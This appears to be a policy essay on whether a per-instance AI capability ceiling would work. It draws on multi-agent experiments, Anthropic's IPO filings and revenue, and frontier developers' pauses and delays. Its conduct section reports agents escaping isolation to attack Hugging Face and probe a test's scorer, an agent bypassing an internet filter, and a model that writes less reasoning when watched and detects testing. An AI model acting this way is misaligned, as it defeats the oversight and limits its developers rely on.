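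Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see how often a team's advantage came only from its extra computation. In one study, averaged over 14 pairs of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a debate among five agents and 74.7% for a vote among the five agents' first answers, before any discussion. Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that used several samples or a matched budget. Teams had beaten a single pass in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single agent could also sample several answers.

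This is less of a problem for a per-instance ceiling than it sounds, because a vote among five copies uses five instances, none of which exceeds the limit. The audit is evidence against having copies talk to each other, at least on questions with short answers. It leaves open how much adding more copies can achieve on its own.

A team may also improve on one kind of accuracy while getting worse on another. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a financial review task. Teams caught more masked defects with two of the four models but raised more false alarms with three. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the single agent's performance on the masked defects left no room for improvement.

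### Many weak copies against a stronger model

In Anthropic's report, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance on the web-browsing test more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. If a ceiling had held a developer at Sonnet 3.7, the tax on this work would have been above 100% after a single upgrade. Anthropic did not publish the size of either gain, so the tax could have been anywhere from slightly above 100% to many times that.

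Wang and colleagues ran the closest published test of the collective idea. They ran ten teams of ten of their Qwen agents and kept the best result. The teams had no manager or assigned roles, and each agent worked separately but could post results on a shared forum. They then compared the Qwen teams with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, at equal dollar cost, which meant about one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents for each Qwen team.

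The Qwen teams beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents at the same price on four of the eight tasks that had enough GPT-5.6 Sol runs for a comparison. On a task that asked agents to fill gaps in a computer-checked proof, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one Qwen team. But eight Qwen teams cost the same as five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and the expected best score was 52.0 out of 100 for the eight teams and 47.9 for the five agents. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high but varied little from run to run, so extra runs did little to raise its best score.

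That is an impressive result for a model of Qwen's size, and it suggests that a ceiling need not be ruinous where software can score every attempt. But the test favoured Qwen in several ways. The researchers priced Qwen by the computer time it used and GPT-5.6 Sol by OpenAI's token prices, which presumably include a profit margin. They also let GPT-5.6 Sol try repeatedly but did not put it into teams, whereas a rival without a ceiling could do both.

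It is unclear how much teams would add to a stronger model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen, teams beat separate agents on three of eight tasks, tied on three and trailed on two. They helped little where one agent already came close to the top score. Running many copies of a weak model may therefore narrow its gap with a strong model on tasks where the strong one already scores near the top. But the strong model can then be used for harder tasks, where teams can help it too.

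*When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that a team with two strong models, one weaker model and a judge to pick the best answer beat an all-strong team at 40% of the cost. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The result supports mixing strong and weak instances, which a ceiling would forbid.

### How large a collective can usefully grow

The collectives in safety proposals contain thousands or billions of instances, far more than any of these experiments used. Wang and colleagues tried teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and scores on all four fell when teams grew from 64 to 100. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Agents copied each other's best solutions, which helped small teams but made large ones settle on a single approach too early. The evidence on large teams is thin because each task had only one or two runs at 100 agents, and the forum's index listed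 only unread posts and the newest 100 titles.

In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose with each agent added beyond that. Adding a manager does not reliably help. Kim and colleagues got their best results on financial tasks from managed teams, but Wang and colleagues found that managed teams did worse than separate agents at every budget on three tasks, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

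Current models also collaborate poorly. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 240 tasks with AI partners. Every model passed most of the basic tasks, but scores fell by 20 to 47 points once a teammate caused a problem. A group of instances could therefore improve considerably without its members getting better at the underlying work. Whoever sets the ceiling would have to decide whether it covers skill at delegating and checking work.

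### A fixed budget on unsolved mathematics

The tasks above mostly have known methods or gradual scores. A ceiling might reduce performance much more on problems where a model either has the necessary idea or does not. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested models on 68 such problems, all conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and had one attempt with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

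A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that every attempt by those four models ran out of budget, so they spent about $81,600 in total without producing a verified proof. Yet the models were close in general ability. On the overall index in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra scored 166, Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, and Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra in software engineering.

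Two successes out of 68 could easily be luck, but further attempts make that less likely. Across all its runs, Astra solved the first of those problems in all six attempts and the second in all four, each time for less than $300. The other four models each tried both problems once, and all eight attempts failed. But a model with a 20% chance per attempt would still fail eight times in a row about one time in six. If the weaker models had that chance, ten attempts would solve such a problem 89% of the time for at most $3,000. Eight failures are too few to tell whether these models need a larger budget or can't solve the problems at any budget.

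The same doubt applies to Astra's own failures. Epoch AI ran more attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and Astra solved three more problems, two of them in only one of three tries. It failed all 172 attempts on 56 others. Even if it had a 1% chance on each attempt, it would fail all 172 of them 18% of the time. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

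Epoch AI did not know Astra's prices when it ran the test, and Astra cost about twice as much as assumed. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost no more than $300 at the real prices, which excluded a third problem that Astra had solved for $405. This may have hurt Astra's score, because it had paced its work to a larger budget than the one it was judged on.

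All five models could delegate work to subagents, but nobody tested whether a large team of GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable instances, or repeated attempts by those models, could match Astra. The Lean checker would make that experiment easy to score.

### Whether copies add quality as well as volume

Tran and Kiela think many reported gains from teams come from uncounted extra computation or from a single agent's trouble with long texts, not from teamwork itself. If they are right, a capped collective can search more widely and produce more, but it won't have ideas that are beyond its members. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams on psychology tasks and standard AI benchmarks and, according to Wang and colleagues' summary, found that they settle on a compromise below the level of their best member.

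Anthropic's engineers argue that groups of agents can accomplish far more than individuals. They compare them to human societies, which they say have become vastly more capable in the information age through coordination more than through changes in individuals. The comparison is limited because people have different training and knowledge, while copies of one model start with the same.

Wang and colleagues have the best evidence that teamwork can add something beyond repeated separate attempts. On one chip-programming task, the average team of ten scored 13.1, while the best of 100 separate agents scored 11.8. The team used a tenth as many agents, so extra computation can't explain its higher score. Agents posted what had worked and what had failed, and others built on it. On the proof-filling task, the best of 100 separate agents was expected to score 19.0, and the best of ten teams 54.8.

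Partial progress is useful in both of those tasks. An agent can measure a slightly faster program and pass it on, and members of a proof project with many gaps can close one gap at a time. Hubinger's condition for a tree of people, that someone can always break a hard task into easier ones, roughly holds there. It may not hold for an open conjecture that needs a new idea, though mathematicians do break many proofs into lemmas. I expect copies to substitute well for a stronger model on tasks that can be divided this way and badly on conjectures that need a new idea, but nobody has tested weaker teams on open conjectures at a matched budget.

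### No model in these studies had a ceiling

The weaker models were weaker because they were small or old, and no developer had deliberately held them at human level. Qwen3.8-27B may exceed a professional at some of Wang and colleagues' tasks and fall far short at others. The studies mainly compare models with each other, so they don't show whether any model matches a typical adult, a professional or the best expert. A developer that deliberately stopped at expert level could use its best training methods to bring every skill up to the limit and train its instances to work together. A collective of those instances would probably do better than one made from a small general-purpose model.

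The gap between Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol, or between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, may be small compared with the gap that would open over several years between a capped model and its uncapped rivals. The longest attempts in these studies also lasted days, whereas a ceiling might prevent AI from completing projects that take people months.

A better test would compare a model whose developer had stopped training it at a chosen human standard with the next, stronger model. Both would get the same budget and could use teams and repeated attempts, and some tasks would have no automatic score. For now, only a frontier developer could run this test, because nobody else has the stronger model before its release or could stop training an otherwise similar model at the chosen level.

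## Market evidence: do customers and investors pay for stronger individual models?

The experiments measure how many extra tokens and repeated attempts a ceiling would require. Customers' current purchases give some idea of whether they would accept this or switch to a rival with a stronger model. The best-documented seller is Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Before selling shares to the public, it had to publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, deserves more trust than an advertisement because investors can sue over false statements in it.

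### What Anthropic told investors

The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers paying for what they used, and little came from regular subscriptions. The company's IPO filing calls this a "pay-for-intelligence" model, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The price of a token depends on the model, so Anthropic can earn more by selling more tokens from the same model or by charging more per token for a stronger one. A per-instance ceiling would eventually block only the second.

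The filing warns that Anthropic's safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that do not limit themselves in the same way, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, adds that the filing says such measures could also cost revenue. The warning shows that Anthropic regards falling behind as a commercial danger, but not how likely or how large the loss would be, because companies list almost anything that might go wrong in this part of a prospectus. A permanent ceiling would restrict Anthropic far more than its current safety measures, which include a delay of more than a month to one training run.

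Yeni Şafak also reports that more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, and concludes that each new version drives sales. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third. Even if customers had kept spending as much on the old models as they did in the first quarter, new models would have earned 72% of the third quarter's revenue. Customers also have little reason to stay with an old model when its replacement costs the same or less. The 80% figure shows that customers adopt new models quickly, but not how much more they would pay for a stronger one.

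### How spending moved in 2026

Anthropic's rise began with Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, calculated that the company's revenue grew 88% in February, according to The Irish Times. In April, Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

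Blodget calculates that Anthropic's monthly growth had fallen to 4% by September. Over the same months, OpenAI's rival coding tool, Codex, was gaining users, and its daily use has risen tenfold since early August, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). The blogger thezvi, who wrote a close reading of the prospectus, blames much of Anthropic's slowdown on the quality of its models relative to rivals'. He writes that users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expects growth to recover because Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put Anthropic ahead again. If he is right, being slightly behind for a few months sharply slowed the company's growth.

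Several other factors could explain the slowdown. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, so the count of Codex users starts after that cut and before Astra's release in September. Hindustan Times reports that Meta and Microsoft, both huge customers, have been pushing staff towards tools built in-house, and that companies of all kinds have begun to limit what their engineers spend on AI. The filing itself mentions a seasonal lull. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much of the slowdown came from weaker models.

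Customers did not leave en masse during the slowdown either. Third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter revenue, and even growth of 4% a month amounts to 60% a year. This is evidence that a developer that is somewhat behind keeps growing, but more slowly. A capped developer would fall further behind every year, and most of its customers could leave without breaking a contract. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

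Anthropic's behaviour suggests it thinks model strength matters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reported that the company was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum since Astra. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three days later. Rivals keep a similar pace. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*, counted more than a dozen new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a single month.

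### Cheap models carry the traffic

The most useful data on what customers choose come from Vercel, a platform where developers run applications and can pick among many companies' models. Yeni Şafak reports that open-weight models handled more than half of Vercel's text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

Anthropic had less than half the traffic and nearly two-thirds of the money, so its customers paid on average about twice as much per unit of text as everyone else on the platform, or more. Developers moved much of their work to cheap models in just four months, but they still paid a premium for some of it. A capped model could presumably keep much of the work that moved to cheap models. Whether it could also keep the premium work depends on how demanding that work is, which Vercel's figures do not show. The figures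 also don't separate Anthropic's most expensive model from its cheaper ones, and Vercel's customers are software developers, who may be quicker than most buyers to switch.

Prices have fallen at every level. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, a drop of 97%. The newspaper also reports that the Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20% in September. NDTV's *Anthropic Launches New Models Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic's newest top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, cost 20% less than the previous versions and run up to 30% faster. This competition suggests that customers care about more than strength.

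But even customers who shop only on price may choose a stronger model, because it can save money by taking fewer wrong turns. The Irish Times reports that, according to Anthropic, one of the company's September models completes tasks 40% more cheaply than its predecessor. If a stronger model costs twice as much per token but needs a third as many tokens to finish a job, the job costs two-thirds as much as it would with the weaker model. A capped developer could make its model cheaper to run, but at some point it could not reduce failed attempts without making the model more capable. It would also face freely downloadable rivals that trail the best closed models by only about four months.

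### Which customers would notice

Ordinary consumers might hardly notice a ceiling. *The unseen acceleration* (2025), in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, summarised a report in The Information that OpenAI was finding that improvements to its models mattered little to the average ChatGPT user. Its explanation was that existing models were already more than good enough for questions such as which film to watch. The finding is second-hand and dates from December 2025, but it fits how consumers choose chatbots. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026 and only 5.4% will use Claude. Claude's strength with businesses has evidently not won over the public, so habit and familiarity probably matter more to consumers than which model is best.

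Much office work is similar. A company that uses AI to sort invoices or answer routine customer emails needs a cheap model that makes few mistakes, and one as good as a qualified professional would be enough. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that some open models are as good as the expensive ones. He called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Those businesses might stay with a developer that capped its models at human level, but only if its prices were also low.

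Software companies would notice a ceiling more. Transformer judged in 2025 that progress was most visible in coding agents, and an agent that finishes longer projects without help saves the customer expensive staff time. If the ceiling were set at the level of a typical professional, the customer would still need its best engineers for the hardest design decisions. Few software companies would reach a ceiling set at the level of the best expert in ordinary work, though they would notice if a rival's model made fewer errors.

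Security is different because a defender has to be as good as the attacker. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic first limited Mythos, which can find and exploit weaknesses in critical software, to certain government agencies, financial institutions and large software providers. For these customers, a model as good as the best human expert might be enough if attackers had nothing better, but useless if they did. Financial traders are in a similar position because they make money by being better than other traders.

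Scientists also buy stronger models, because a laboratory that wants a proof or a new drug needs a model that can find it, whatever its competitors have. Astra's lead on the open Erdős problems suggests that a small difference in general ability can decide whether such a customer gets a result at all. Anthropic's *Announcements* page describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as its most capable models for "daunting technical work", and names coding, finance and the sciences, which are largely the fields a ceiling would hurt most.

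The customers who would notice a cap probably make up a minority of users but provide most of the revenue. Businesses provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to the Morningstar interview, and Financial Express reports that the five largest customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. A capped developer could therefore keep most of its users and still fail because it lost a few dozen large accounts.

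Existing customers have also expanded their use very quickly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier would now be spending roughly $900. Some of that growth must come from stronger models that can do more kinds of work, and some from customers giving the same kinds of work to many more instances. A ceiling would gradually remove the first source of growth but leave the second.

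Customers are also starting to buy collectives of agents. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than 1,000 agents at a time, according to Hindustan Times. A per-instance ceiling is supposed to leave developers free to sell this kind of product. But the instance coordinating the agents is one of the company's most capable models, and no human manager personally directs 1,000 people. If a ceiling covered managing agents, Anthropic might have to replace that instance with a hierarchy of weaker managers, which would add the coordination overhead that Wang et al. and Kim et al. measured.

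### The developer as its own customer

A frontier developer also uses its own models to write software and do research. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. In the year to that month, the company's revenue grew by about 1,200% and its headcount by about 170%. Better models can't explain all of that difference, but Anthropic credits them with making its technology faster and more efficient to develop and run, according to Hindustan Times. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, its spending on computing rose about sixfold while sales rose about thirtyfold, so computing fell from 251% of sales to 48%.

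Developers have a stronger motive to exceed a ceiling than their sales figures suggest, because stronger instances could also speed up their own research. If they made a developer's research 50% faster, it would do three years' work in two. A rival that kept to the ceiling would lose customers to the better product and then fall further behind on the next one, which the leader would build with better tools. According to a paraphrase by thezvi, a critic of Anthropic's approach to safety, Anthropic says in its filing that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its models would improve their successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If the paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic has told investors that its future depends on a process that a ceiling would prohibit once the models passed human level.

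Money is not the only motive for building stronger models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints in which the critic Nathan Calvin says that Anthropic spends heavily on computing to accelerate its own AI research. The list also includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Someone who believes this would think a ceiling on one company hands influence to less careful rivals, and might oppose it even if it cost nothing.

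Two things would reduce what a developer lost internally by keeping the ceiling. First, a developer that expected every rival to keep it would have no use for research aimed only at exceeding it, though it would still want faster work on efficiency, security and products. Second, current models already write nearly all of Anthropic's code, so large numbers of human-level instances could do much of the remaining work. The loss would be greatest in choosing experiments and interpreting surprising results, because extra copies help least with judgements that are hard to check.

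### What investors are paying for

By 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of $58 billion to $64 billion. Investors who pay this price expect the company to become much larger. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, which is 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. They had valued it at roughly $2 trillion before the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. Slower growth probably contributed to the fall, although CNA also says rising bond yields had made investors more cautious about new listings in general.

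Investors may not care whether growth comes from stronger instances or from more of them. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Most of that computing power could run capped instances instead of training uncapped ones, so a ceiling wouldn't waste it if customers wanted far more human-level work than they buy today. If they didn't, Anthropic would still owe much of the money. Large commitments made in expectation of rapid growth make it harder for a company to accept a limit that might slow that growth.

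Anthropic's outside shareholders could not easily vote down a ceiling. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, so its directors could probably justify a ceiling more easily than those of an ordinary company. Investors would respond by selling, which would make it harder for the company to raise more money and reduce the value of the founders' shares.

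### If every seller had the same ceiling

All of this evidence comes from customers choosing among models already on sale. It suggests that a developer that stopped strengthening its models while others continued would lose its most valuable customers first, and more of them each year. It can't show how much customers would spend if every developer stopped at the same level.

A shared ceiling would remove some of the demand for stronger models. A bank that wants the best security model because attackers may have an equally good one could accept a weaker model if attackers were also limited to weaker ones, and traders would no longer have to match each other's upgrades. A laboratory looking for a new drug would still lose something, because its demand does not depend on which models others have. For routine work, customers would compare a capped instance with a human employee, and the instance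 would often be much cheaper. Developers would compete on price, speed and reliability, as they partly do now. Total spending might still grow for years as businesses found more work to give the models.

A temporary restriction on one seller would be easier to study, such as the one in June 2026, when the US government limited access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over safety concerns. It lifted the limits on Fable after Anthropic added software to block more cybersecurity tasks. Customers' spending records could show how many moved to OpenAI or Google during the restriction, how many switched to a weaker Claude model, and how many came back afterwards. That would be a fair test of what one developer loses by stopping alone, though a few weeks is too short for its rivals to build much of a lead.

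## Conduct: what developers did when restraint was costly

No frontier developer appears to have adopted a standing per-instance ceiling. OpenAI came closest in November 2026, when it called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. But it wanted industry-wide standards and did not commit itself to any level. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI specified no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

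The closest evidence is therefore how developers behaved when other kinds of restraint went against their interests. Since 2025 they have weakened several safety promises, but have also withheld finished models and postponed training runs they wanted to start.

### Promises and their revision

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that was too risky until the right protections were in place. Other leading developers later published their own frameworks.

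The first retreat was a small one, from Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level-three protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy gave only broad thresholds for level four, without the promised tests to warn that a model was approaching it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had made the 2023 text out of date, and that the board must approve every change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic therefore had a formal procedure for changing its promises, but it also judged its own compliance, and a breach would have damaged only its reputation.

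The February 2026 revision went much further. Version 3.0 replaced the commitment that could have stopped a release with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic will now hold back dangerous AI only while it believes it has "a significant lead". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the rest keep moving quickly.

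Kaplan's reasoning matches the two-developer game, and the new rule resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a larger lead allows more caution. But Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Anthropic does not consider a few months a significant lead, the exception will apply almost all the time.

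OpenAI's 2025 clause lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is at least an event that outsiders can see. But neither this exception nor Anthropic's would suit a capability ceiling. OpenAI's would let a developer exceed the ceiling as soon as any rival released a model above it. Anthropic's would end the ceiling once rivals caught up, which they would be certain to do if the developer stopped at human level while they continued.

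Developers should feel the most pressure to use such exceptions at the level where the ceiling would apply. In February 2024, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told the journalist behind Obsolete that voluntary governance works only for a time, and that competitive pressure takes over near human-level AI. That is one anonymous opinion, but the revisions that followed are consistent with it. A promise that a company later weakens may still help, because legislators find it easier to require a practice that companies have already followed.

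### What developers held back in 2026

Developers accepted real limits in the same year that Anthropic weakened its pledge. The companies themselves decided when each limit would begin and what would end it.

| Developer | What it held back | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | February to June | Skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses |
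| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | August | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September | Agents reaching outside systems |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | November to January at the earliest | Security of the model's weights, and alignment |

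Anthropic's Mythos model is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished product. Anthropic announced a preview in April but said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. Tech Trenches reported that an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, but it still restricts the Mythos line to vetted organisations. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding Mythos from February to June.

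Nobody outside Anthropic can check that estimate, and the company's sales show no obvious damage. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, while Mythos was unavailable to most customers. It might have earned more with Mythos on general sale. But a company whose existing products are selling that fast can afford to withhold one. A developer bound by a capability ceiling would have to keep holding back even after its growth had slowed.

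### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

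OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

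80,000 Hours instead attributes the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Both discoveries probably contributed, since a company that has just lost control of some agents has more reason to worry about a model that is better at hacking.

The tests during the pause gave OpenAI little reassurance. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to ordinary use. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less in that log. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The rollout began on 3 September, six days after the largest run resumed. The August pause therefore gave OpenAI time for security work and tests, but OpenAI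 did not require a clear result from those tests before release.

The second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

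OpenAI wrote in November that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. It referred to the pause in the past tense but gave no date for its end. The company also complained that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, which is the same reason a ceiling fails in the monthly game.

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, two days after the chatbot incident and minutes after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a polemic against Amodei's proposals. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal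 tests.

Shelving a finished model costs more than postponing one, because the developer has already paid to train it, but OpenAI could still release the model later or learn from it. According to Freedom Bunker, unnamed people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic said in late November that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale. These companies would find a rule against building such models much harder to accept than a rule against selling them.

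The July attack also involved many instances acting together, and a per-instance ceiling would not have limited their number. OpenAI responded to this collective behaviour by delaying work on stronger individual models, partly because those were the models it was about to train.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) said no incident had prompted the delay. He presented the company's measures as first steps towards rules he wants the law to impose on everyone.

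*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing, and it paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse-detection classifiers improved. It still launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the period when it had originally planned to start pretraining.

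Moving staff may be the larger concession. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely from the teams that build stronger models to alignment and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others. Some of them are senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Part of their work is to secure the company's own systems, where Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. A company can restart a training run in a day, but rebuilding a research team takes much longer, so these transfers could slow Anthropic well after January.

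Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are so close together and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. His rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. Freedom Bunker lists these releases as evidence against the delay, but they can't show how much the delay hurt Amodei's company. Developers planned most of them long before Amodei's essay, and the effect of starting a training run late will appear only when the model would have gone on sale.

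Anthropic accepts less restraint alone than it would accept alongside its rivals. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop stronger ones, with safety research exempt, while Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment, so it may have other reasons for starting with a short wait. But the proposed legal wait is at least four times as long, which suggests that the fear of falling behind determines much of what a company will do by itself.

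### Whether outsiders can check a delay

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic reported both the plan and the change to it, and will decide when its security work is good enough. A critic on X suggested that the company had missed its schedule and then presented the delay as moral restraint.

The best reply is in Anthropic's prospectus. The company said on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, to strengthen protection against theft of its weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something. Anthropic also filed before the planned November start, so it did not invent the explanation after missing its date, although it could have known in October that it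 would be late.

Legal liability protects investors better than the public. A court could establish whether a company postponed a training run more easily than why. A company that had both a technical problem and a security concern could truthfully mention only the security concern. Shareholders would also have little to sue over if a company quietly ended a voluntary delay early, since having the model sooner would probably raise revenue. Liability would therefore do more to make companies disclose their restraint than to make them maintain it.

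The 14-day wait is harder to verify. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt. Amodei suggests that evaluators inside a company could judge where to draw the line, but Tech Trenches complains that he does not say who checks the 14 days or logs the jobs that used the new model. Such a log would be simple to keep and useful to an inspector. But thezvi argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully given outside evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

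### What investors made of the delay

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei published the essay, ABC News reported. Several other things happened at the same time, so the rise is not strong evidence that investors do not punish restraint.

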